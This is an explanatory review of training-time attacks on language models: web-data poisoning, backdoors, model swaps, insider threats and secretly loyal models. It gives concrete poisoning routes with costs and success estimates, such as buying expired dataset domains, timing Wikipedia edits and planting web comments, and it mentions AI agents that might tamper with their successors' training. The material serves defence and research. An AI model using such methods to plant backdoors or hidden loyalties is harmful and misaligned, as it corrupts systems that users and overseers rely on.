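# Training-time attacks on AI models: poisoned data, tampered weights and insiders

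## What a training-time attacker can change

A language model gets its behavior from training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers choose a network design, a training procedure and a very large amount of text. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the text well. Anyone who can alter the text, the procedure or the weights can therefore alter what the model does. A training-time attack tries to do this before the model goes into use. The attacker might post documents for a developer's crawler to collect, add bad examples to a dataset that the developer buys, or swap a finished file of weights for a doctored one. An inference-time attack works through the model's inputs without changing the model. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or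 file that the model will process).

Security specialists class training-time attacks as attacks on integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines for AI systems as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behavior. Integrity is separate from secrecy, because stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't change how the model behaves, while a training-time attacker may steal nothing and still corrupt the developer's own copy.

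### From web crawl to released model

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for every stage of training its models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models are small next to the commercial leaders of 2026, whose recipes probably differ considerably in the details, but the order of the stages is much the same across developers.

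The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The team then scored the remaining documents by topic and quality and drew up a final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments). Of these, 76% came from Common Crawl, about 14% from academic PDFs and about 7% from code on GitHub. Anyone who can publish a web page or code repository can add to the pool behind such a mix without contacting the developer, but they can't control whether their page survives the filtering. Filters like these are designed to remove junk, and there is no obvious reason why a fluent page written for a bad purpose would fail them. Deduplication is a bigger obstacle for an attacker because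 it reduces a thousand identical copies to one. Exact copies made up 67% of Olmo's filtered pool.

Attackers can also target the filters that screen training data. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier partly on public collections of chatbot conversations, so data from outside the team influenced how the classifier judges other outside data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who degrades a filter makes it easier to get poisoned data into later stages of the pipeline.

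Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole data mix. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with a higher share of mathematics, code and worked questions. The team held question-and-answer data back for these later stages partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores. Anyone who supplied that data would presumably have the same outsized influence. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days for the larger model. During that time, an intruder or an employee with access to storage could in principle change the data, the training code or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

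Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, about 2.3 million of them for Olmo 3's reasoning version. Many of the prompts came from public collections, including logs of real users' chats and messages from volunteers, and other developers' models wrote the answers. A data supplier, an annotator or the maker of one of those answering models could therefore influence what the new model imitates. In preference training, which comes next, the model receives pairs of answers and learns to favor the better one. Anyone who can mislabel the pairs can teach it to favor the worse one. Many developers pay people to judge the pairs, but the Olmo team built its 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family. Reinforcement learning comes last.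 The model attempts tasks (roughly 100,000 prompts for Olmo 3), and an automatic checker or a judging model scores the attempts. At this stage an attacker would target the prompts, the checker or the judge.

The developer then releases the model, either as a service on its own servers or as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Other people fine-tune open-weight models and often upload the results, so a distributor can upload a tampered model and describe it as legitimate. Even when a model stays on private servers, someone with internal access can replace the approved weights with poisoned ones, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap.

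### Five kinds of access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for these attacks and sorts them partly by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control of some training data, so that the attacker can add or alter examples to make the model learn what the attacker wants. Model poisoning requires control of the model's weights. The taxonomy also lists control of source code, which covers the training program and the third-party libraries it relies on. In the pipeline above, five kinds of attacker have these capabilities.

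| Attacker | What they can reach | Capability in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can post online | Pages, code and datasets that a crawler may collect; ratings of a chatbot's answers | Control of a sliver of training data, with no guarantee that it is used |
| Data supplier or annotator | The examples and judgments they deliver | Control of training data, usually including its labels |
| Distributor of weights | The model file that others download | Control of the model |
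| Intruder | Whatever the stolen credentials open | Data, model or source code |
| Employee | Whatever the job requires, plus knowledge of the checks | Data, model or source code |

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers by who they are. They judge nation-states the most likely to try, and insiders and terrorist organizations moderately likely. They also include misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems that work inside a laboratory and might tamper with the training of their successors. A government could appear in any row of the table, since it can post web pages, set up a data supplier or recruit an employee. The rows, which describe access, are more useful than motives for working out what a given attack requires.

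Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish pretraining data, which outsiders can poison by what they liken to "spray and pray", from post-training data, which they say mostly takes insider access to poison because developers source it privately. That is probably right for a closed laboratory that writes its own examples, but it fits Olmo 3 badly because many of its post-training prompts came from public datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they concede that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Banerjee and Aarne also describe how ordinary users could try to poison post-training data by coaxing a chatbot into undesirable answers and rating them highly, in the hope that the developer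 trains on the ratings.

### A harmless backdoor and how to measure it

Suppose a developer trains a small English-language model on one million documents, and an attacker wants the model to switch to German whenever a prompt names a certain invented town. The attacker writes 200 documents that start in English, mention the town and continue in German, and gets them into the corpus. Souly and colleagues ran experiments with a similar language-switching attack.

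Training pushes the weights toward whatever continuation the documents contain. Nearly a million documents follow ordinary English sentences with more English, so the model does too. Only the attacker's 200 documents show what follows the town's name, so the model learns to continue as they do. The result is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the town's name. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal use because a common one would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

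The poison count in this example is 200. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the data, about 0.02%. If the developer collects ten million documents next time and the attacker does nothing more, the count stays at 200 and the rate drops to about 0.002%. Whether the second model is safer depends on whether the count or the rate determines if the attack succeeds, which is an empirical question. The rate can also differ depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the training data of a model with 13 billion parameters. At 1,680 tokens each, the documents made up 420,000 of about 260 billion tokens, a rate of 0.00016%.

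To test the backdoor, the attacker (or a researcher in that role) might give the finished model 1,000 prompts that contain the town's name. If 940 of the replies are in German, the attack success rate is 94%. Souly and colleagues also report two other measures. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing something that resembles the trigger, such as a town with a similar name. An attacker wants all three to be high. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts measures only clean accuracy, which is 100% for a model with a perfect backdoor.

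Success rates from different experiments are not always comparable, because what counts as success depends on the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and they measured its effect by how much less predictable the text became when the trigger was present, not by a percentage.

### Degrading, biasing, planting

Instead of planting a backdoor, the same attacker could have aimed to make the model worse, so that its English fills with errors or it fails at tasks it should manage. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to expose it fairly easily. That seems right for large losses, but a loss of a point or two on a benchmark would be noticeable only with a good record of how well the model should have done.

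They call everything else subversion, in which the model serves the attacker's ends. The crude version is a bias that operates everywhere, as if the toy model slipped into German in all sorts of conversations or, more realistically, favored one government's account of events. Evaluators can find such a bias by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Conditional behavior is harder to find because the model passes every test that lacks the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne place secret loyalties, which are concealed dispositions to advance a particular actor's interests without any trigger, at the opposite end of the scale from the crude bias.

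NIST classifies these attacks slightly differently. Its availability poisoning corresponds roughly to sabotage, and backdoor poisoning means what it means here. Targeted poisoning falls between the two and changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. An example would be a model that gives one false answer about one company but is otherwise sound. Nobody needs to insert a trigger, because the question itself is enough to produce the false answer.

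### The 2017 experiments

Poisoning attacks predate language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to attacks on systems for recognizing computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg presented the first backdoor in *BadNets* in 2017. To poison image classifiers, they added copies of training images with a small mark and a false label, and the networks learned to connect the mark with the label. Their street-sign classifiers read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the sign carried a particular sticker. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned network, so a customer who checked the model on clean test images would have accepted it. Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of customer, one who pays an outside firm to do the training and one who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. To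 test the second case, they retrained a poisoned classifier for American signs on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor was weaker but survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the mark.

### Compared with an attacker who can only send inputs

By 2017, researchers knew that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier nobody had tampered with. Gu and colleagues described such inputs as exploiting bugs already in the model, whereas in their own attack the attacker installs the flaw and can choose any convenient trigger. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognize properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently.

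Someone who jailbreaks a language model has to work with whatever weaknesses the finished model has, but learns within seconds whether an attempt worked and can try again. Someone who poisons web data acts once, long in advance, with little way of knowing whether it will work. The Olmo 3 models came out in late 2025, and the web pages in their training data date from before the end of 2024, so a person who had planted a document for them would have waited most of a year or longer to find out whether it made any difference. The advantage of poisoning is that the planted behavior is in the weights, so it reaches every user of every copy of the model.

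A backdoor also needs a second step, in which someone presents the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, among attacks on predictive models such as classifiers, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs. For the toy model, someone has to type the name of the town. How hard this step is depends on the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when it detects contextual signs of a US government codebase. An attacker who planted this backdoor would never need to send the model anything, because the agency's own programmers would supply the trigger as they worked.

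## Three views of how serious the threat is

Researchers largely agree that training-time attacks can work, but they disagree about who could carry one out against a large language model and whether an attacker would choose this method over an easier one. Some think outsiders can already poison the web data used to train these models and that developers underrate the danger. Others, many of them from industrial security, regard poisoning as a mostly academic worry. A third group worries less about outsiders than about people with access to a developer's private data and weights.

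### Practical and underrated

The case for worrying about outsiders starts with how much text a model needs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a move from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions that nobody can check by hand. Developers accepted the loss of quality because neural networks tolerate a lot of random error. Deliberate error is harder to tolerate because a poisoner's examples all push the model toward the same behavior, while random mistakes give it no consistent pattern to learn.

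In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who has little skill, little money and no inside knowledge, but can change what a small number of web addresses serve. When they wrote, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They suggested that one reason was that earlier papers had assumed an attacker could alter the training data and had gone straight to studying the effects. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Carlini said that about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems) had been followed by almost no "real" attacks. He blamed researchers for studying how much damage an attack could do instead of whether anyone could carry it out. That explains why the papers were of little use to attackers, but it doesn't quite explain why attackers, who don't usually depend on published research,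 hadn't found a way to alter the data themselves.

The other half of the case is that an attacker may need very few documents. Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, so the number of poisoned documents needed would grow with the dataset. At 0.1%, an attacker would need almost ten million documents to poison the 9.7 billion left after Olmo 3's deduplication. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough at every model size they tried. Anthropic, which ran that study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues in its summary that writing 250 documents is trivial compared with writing millions, and that many more people could therefore attempt an attack. If the result holds for the largest models, collecting more clean text gives a developer no extra protection.

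In the same summary, Anthropic concedes that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. It also says that attackers' main difficulty has been getting any material into the dataset at all, rather than supplying enough examples, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer. The team therefore claims only that poisoning may be more practical than people believed, and that defenders should hear about it early because they have more to gain from the warning than attackers do.

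A more recent paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), considers one way around the access problem, in which attackers put text on pages that other people own, for instance through public comments. It borrows the term "computational propaganda" for this method. It also argues that a developer who discovers poison in a pretraining corpus may have to retrain the model from scratch, so even a fairly unlikely attack could be worth guarding against.

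### Mostly academic

Skeptics usually begin with economics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers take the cheapest route to their goal and that defenders sensibly spend their money on the most likely threats. Academic attacks often compute gradients, which show how to change an input so that it misleads a model as much as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They then looked at about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion tricks that had been around for decades.

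This is good evidence about how criminals behave, but it comes from inference-time attacks and applies to poisoning only by analogy. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. The analogy is weak in one respect, because planting a few hundred web pages requires no gradients, so an attacker who prefers crude methods might find the simplest kind of poisoning appealing.

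He, Xing and colleagues (2025) make the skeptical case about language models in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They say that papers on poisoning seldom justify the assumption that an attacker can reach the data. Large developers typically don't disclose their datasets. Meta trained its Llama models mostly on web text, but first put that text through safety filters, text cleaning and several kinds of quality filter. Developers also supervise the writing and labeling of post-training data.

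An attacker who gets past all this loses control over what happens next, and usually knows nothing about the next stage's data and algorithms. Preference training may overwrite what a model picked up from poisoned instructions, and a customer's own fine-tuning, or even the examples in a prompt, may dilute what remains. If the attacker has an even chance at each of four independent hurdles, the attack works about one time in sixteen, and the attacker may wait a year to learn the result. But an attacker who keeps posting material gets many tries. The hurdles also aren't really independent, because a filter that misses one well-written poisoned page will probably miss others like it. He and colleagues still don't dismiss the threat. They ask researchers to design attacks that cope with realistic data collection, and suggest web crawling as a promising place to look.

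The bluntest verdict comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They ask whether an ordinary company should pay for a model that is harder to attack but somewhat less accurate. If attacks cost no more than ordinary errors, and training costs are ignored, the trade is worthwhile only when

$$z < A \cdot p,$$

where $z$ is the accuracy given up, $A$ is the normal model's accuracy and $p$ is the share of predictions that are attacks. A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its predictions can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues put $p$ at roughly zero, which leaves nothing worth giving up.

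They rate poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with limited knowledge of the system and "impractical" for those who know everything about it, since anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan. They also point to simple precautions, such as signing labeled data cryptographically to reveal later changes and going back to older copies of a dataset. None of the eight supposedly real-world attacks they reviewed involved poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. However, they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages.

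Raff and colleagues' risk table multiplies a near-zero probability of poisoning by a large cost and gets an expected loss of about zero. That doesn't follow. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $1 million a year. They based the entries on their own judgment and say they describe the average company, not every possible target. The entries may not apply to a less typical company, such as a developer whose model writes software for thousands of other firms.

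Many practitioners share the skepticism. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 of them. About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next twelve months unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Others doubted that an attacker existed, and one wrote, "we do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it". At least some actors now are motivated, whether or not filters would stop them. In January 2026 Landymore, in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers to damage the models.

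*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 271 practitioners, with figures relevant to the argument about access. Of the respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Most of the academic poisoning attacks used for comparison altered 10–30% of the training data, a share that few respondents' systems would have exposed. But 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, which exposes them to tampered downloads. The respondents worked in fields such as healthcare, cars and security, so their answers are weak evidence about a laboratory that trains on most of the public web.

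Companies have not always been so relaxed. When Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, poisoning was the attack that worried them most, perhaps because they remembered Tay, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports a correlation between a background in cybersecurity and concern about such attacks. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the calm in industry, although people who already worry about attacks are also more likely to go into security.

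### The danger from people with access

Banerjee and Aarne accept much of what the skeptics say about outsiders, but most of those objections are weak against a company insider. An insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. They can also poison a late stage of training, when little further training remains to undo the effect. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attackers to come from the web.

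They also agree with the skeptics that ordinary criminals can earn more from ransomware or stolen data. States have other motives and can be patient. In the scenario that opens their report, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its filters and then flood public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass them. The coding agent trained on this data plants subtle bugs in American software. The operatives never need to edit the company's data, because the break-in shows them how to get past the filters and the poison reaches the company through the web. Outsiders can therefore use inside knowledge without inside control of the data, which blurs the line between outsiders and insiders.

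The larger fear is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves a particular actor. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, urge researchers to prioritize this threat, and they count hostile states and AI company executives among the actors a model might serve. Banerjee, in his own essay, calls it the most severe long-term threat. An AI that could seize power for itself could also seize it for somebody else, it might hide its intentions well, and it could pass the loyalty on to models it helps train.

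His argument assumes that training can reliably instill a disposition and that other people would find it difficult to prove that the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them. They are in slight tension, because an attacker also wants proof that the model has become loyal, though the attacker at least knows what to test for.

Taking this threat seriously doesn't require believing that secretly loyal models already exist. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, expects attackers to wait until a model could stage a coup, persuade people at a superhuman level or instill loyalties in its successors. He judged Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, not worth attacking. He thinks instilling loyalties in successors would require, among other things, junior-level skill in software engineering, which leading models now have. If attackers are waiting, that would explain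 the lack of known cases, but it also means that this lack tells us very little about whether he is right. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a concession from the same camp that making a model subtly favor someone is a long way from making it reason strategically on that person's behalf.

### Mixed positions

These positions overlap a good deal. In the talk where he called poisoning a practical threat, Carlini also stressed that real attacks were rare. Banerjee considers the evidence mixed on whether pretraining poison can do significant harm, and he is unsure how worrying ordinary backdoors are. He also doubts his own 2028 scenario, because a backdoor that activates in every American codebase would probably show up in testing before release. One triggered by an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect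 far fewer users.

People also disagree partly because they have different victims in mind. Someone could consistently think that a hospital with its own scan classifier can ignore poisoning, that a company that trains on the open web can't, and that the worst case would still start with an employee.

### Where the disagreement is factual

Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can answer, at least in part:

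1. Can an outsider's text get through crawling, deduplication and filtering into the data that a large developer actually uses?
2. Does the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stay flat as models and datasets grow, and does it stay small for behavior more harmful than gibberish?
3. Does later safety training remove planted behavior?
4. How much poison does it take to corrupt instruction, preference or agent-training data, and who is able to put it there?
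5. Can an attacker make a coding model write insecure or malicious code without spoiling its ordinary work?
6. If a company fine-tunes a poisoned open-weight model, does the planted behavior come with it?
7. What can insiders and intruders do that outsiders can't, and how close is anyone to training in a secret loyalty that needs no trigger?
8. Can defenders find poison in the data or the finished model when they don't know the trigger?
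9. Do signatures, access controls and provenance records stop people who have legitimate access, including executives with the authority to override them?
10. Has anyone carried out such an attack outside the laboratory, and would the victim have noticed?
11. What does poisoning cost, how well does it stay hidden and what does it gain, compared with a jailbreak or a prompt injection against a finished model?

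## Whether outsiders can get poisoned text into a web-scraped corpus

To poison a scraped corpus, an outsider has to change something that the developer will later collect, and the change has to survive cleaning. Carlini and colleagues studied the first step and found two ways to do it without guessing which pages a crawler will visit, because anyone can find out in advance either where a dataset's users will look or when its makers will copy a page.

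### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. LAION-5B, one of the best known, lists about five billion addresses. Maintainers do this because hosting the images would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. But whoever controls an address can change what it serves after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one image at the address and a later user gets another.

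The simplest way to control an address is to buy its domain. Owners only rent domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take the name over. In 2022 the team checked three datasets of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. The share of images on expired domains ran from 0.29% in the largest dataset to 6.48% in the oldest. Not all of those domains were for sale, so the team calculated how many images an attacker could control by buying the available ones, starting with the cheapest per image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

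Older lists of web addresses are easier to poison, but new ones can be poisoned too. Collecting the addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains to lapse. On the day the list was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the lapsed domains behind 0.1% of it.

This attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check whether they are, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, served only error messages from them and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the team's domains. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

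They also simulated the damage on their own machines. This kind of attacker can't edit captions, so the team chose web addresses they could have bought whose captions already contained a chosen word, and put the same unrelated image at 1,000 of them (0.00025% of LAION-400M). A model trained on the altered data gave the image the intended false label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, with a 90% success rate.

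The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. After they contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets published cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional because it also rejects harmlessly resized pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only 1.1 million still matched their originals. Three more datasets were released without hashes in 2023, after the paper came out.

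*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose makers avoid the problem by hosting their own copies of the images, which they could do because they understood the images to be out of copyright. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on backdoored models, still calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "increasingly practical" and uses expired domains as an example.

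For language models, the $60 figure overstates the risk somewhat. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so someone who buys a domain after a release can't change the text in that release, though they might influence later crawls.

### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

The second route suits pages that an attacker can change only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a copy. But copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used public records of earlier runs to predict when it would reach a given article, and most of their predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. An attacker can edit the article just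 before that moment, which the team calls frontrunning. The poisoned text then stays in the copy even if a moderator reverts the edit soon afterward.

Such an edit fails if it is made after the page is copied, or so early that an editor reverts it first. The team found from 18 months of edit history that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They combined this with the errors in their predictions of when pages would be copied, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would get into the English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tend to be easier targets because they are copied faster and at more predictable times.

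The team made no edits, and they doubt that anyone could poison Wikipedia at these rates, since it limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds. Poisoning 250 articles would then take about 3,800 edits, which administrators would probably notice, though poisoning a handful of chosen articles looks quite feasible. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

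### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, where an attacker can't know which ones the developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates the odds for an attacker who leaves comments on such pages. The estimate is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

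$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. The added text is captured if it remains after software converts the page to plain text, and it is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's quality checks.

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of those pages and replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words long on average. They then ran the text extractor used for Dolma 3, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Dolma 3's filters let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three gives

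$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed 250 documents, and 250 divided by this probability is roughly 190,000 attempts. The losses fall as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
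| Page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

This is the series of obstacles that He and colleagues described, with measured probabilities instead of guesses. A program can post the comments automatically.

The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, not much below the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. This is probably because the filters judge a whole page, so a short comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. That would also explain why the comments were no more likely to survive after an AI model repeatedly reworded them using feedback from the filters. Deduplication made no difference either, because the team's version compared whole documents, and two articles with the same comment are still different documents.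 A developer who also removed repeated passages might catch more of the planted comments.

In one respect, the figure of 190,000 attempts overstates how hard the attack is. Most of those attempts are visits to pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip, and only about 6,500 involve posting anything. Most of the pages that the language filter removes are also ones that an attacker who wants English text would never have chosen.

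Other factors could make the attack harder. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the 190,000 becomes about 820,000. The formula also doesn't account for moderators or spam filters that delete a comment before the crawler arrives. The team couldn't measure how often this happens because they posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid harming real sites. They acknowledge that hidden protections against bots may make their estimate too high.

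The figure of 250 documents is also only a rough guide to how many comments an attacker would need. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 37-word comment is about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would take more than six million attempts. Graf and colleagues found that small models pretrained on such comments picked up the planted preferences, but they set the amount of poisoned text as a share of tokens and didn't test 250 comments.

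### Advertisements and rewriting

Anyone can pay to put text on other people's pages as advertising, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running a script when someone opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saves these slots empty.

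The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that did run them. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. A few contained readable text, but advertisers hadn't written any of it. The team left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves individually, so this result covers only automatically placed advertisements.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can also remove poisoned text. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions in 1.0%, but claims that one company's products were better than another's survived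 in 65.3%.

Adding rewriting to the formula as a fourth factor raises the number of attempts from 190,000 to about 285,000 for a planted claim and to more than 15 million for gibberish. Rewriting is therefore a strong defense against gibberish, the kind of poison for which Souly and colleagues found the 250-document threshold, but a weak one against propaganda. Harmful answers meant to weaken a model's restrictions fell in between. They survived in 70% of documents, but the meaningless string that triggered them survived in only 6.7%. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive more often, because paraphrasing is less likely to remove words that have meaning.

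### What closed laboratories collect

All of these survival rates come from one openly published pipeline. Commercial developers reveal much less, although EU law now requires them to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and pages from the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's ClaudeBot. A comment that reaches Common Crawl can therefore reach both companies' raw data, but it is unclear what happens to it next. OpenAI mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering but gives no thresholds or pass rates. On its page about Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification". Neither company's summary states whether the company removes comments or rewrites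 web pages.

The summaries also contain little about which sites the crawlers visit. Under the official template, companies should list the top 10% of scraped domain names, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe kinds of site, such as technical documentation and document-sharing services. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries, found many of them vague or incomplete.

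Both companies say their crawlers respect paywalls and the instructions that sites post for bots. Sites give different crawlers different instructions and change them over time, so no two crawls cover quite the same web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. This is speculative, but if the sites that block crawlers are also the ones that moderate their comments, newer crawls will contain a larger share of pages that are easy to poison.

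The summaries suggest that an attacker might see a result sooner than Olmo 3's schedule implies. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, and the model went on sale in the EU on September 3. Anthropic's crawl for Claude Opus 5 continued into July 2026, the month the model was released, though pages collected that late may have gone only into the last stages of training.

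## How many poisoned examples are enough

How hard it is to poison a corpus depends on how much poison the attacker has to add. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made the older assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, which they set at 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, a backdoor that produced gibberish worked even at 0.001%. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given poison rate always meant the same amount of poison, and the experiments couldn't show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

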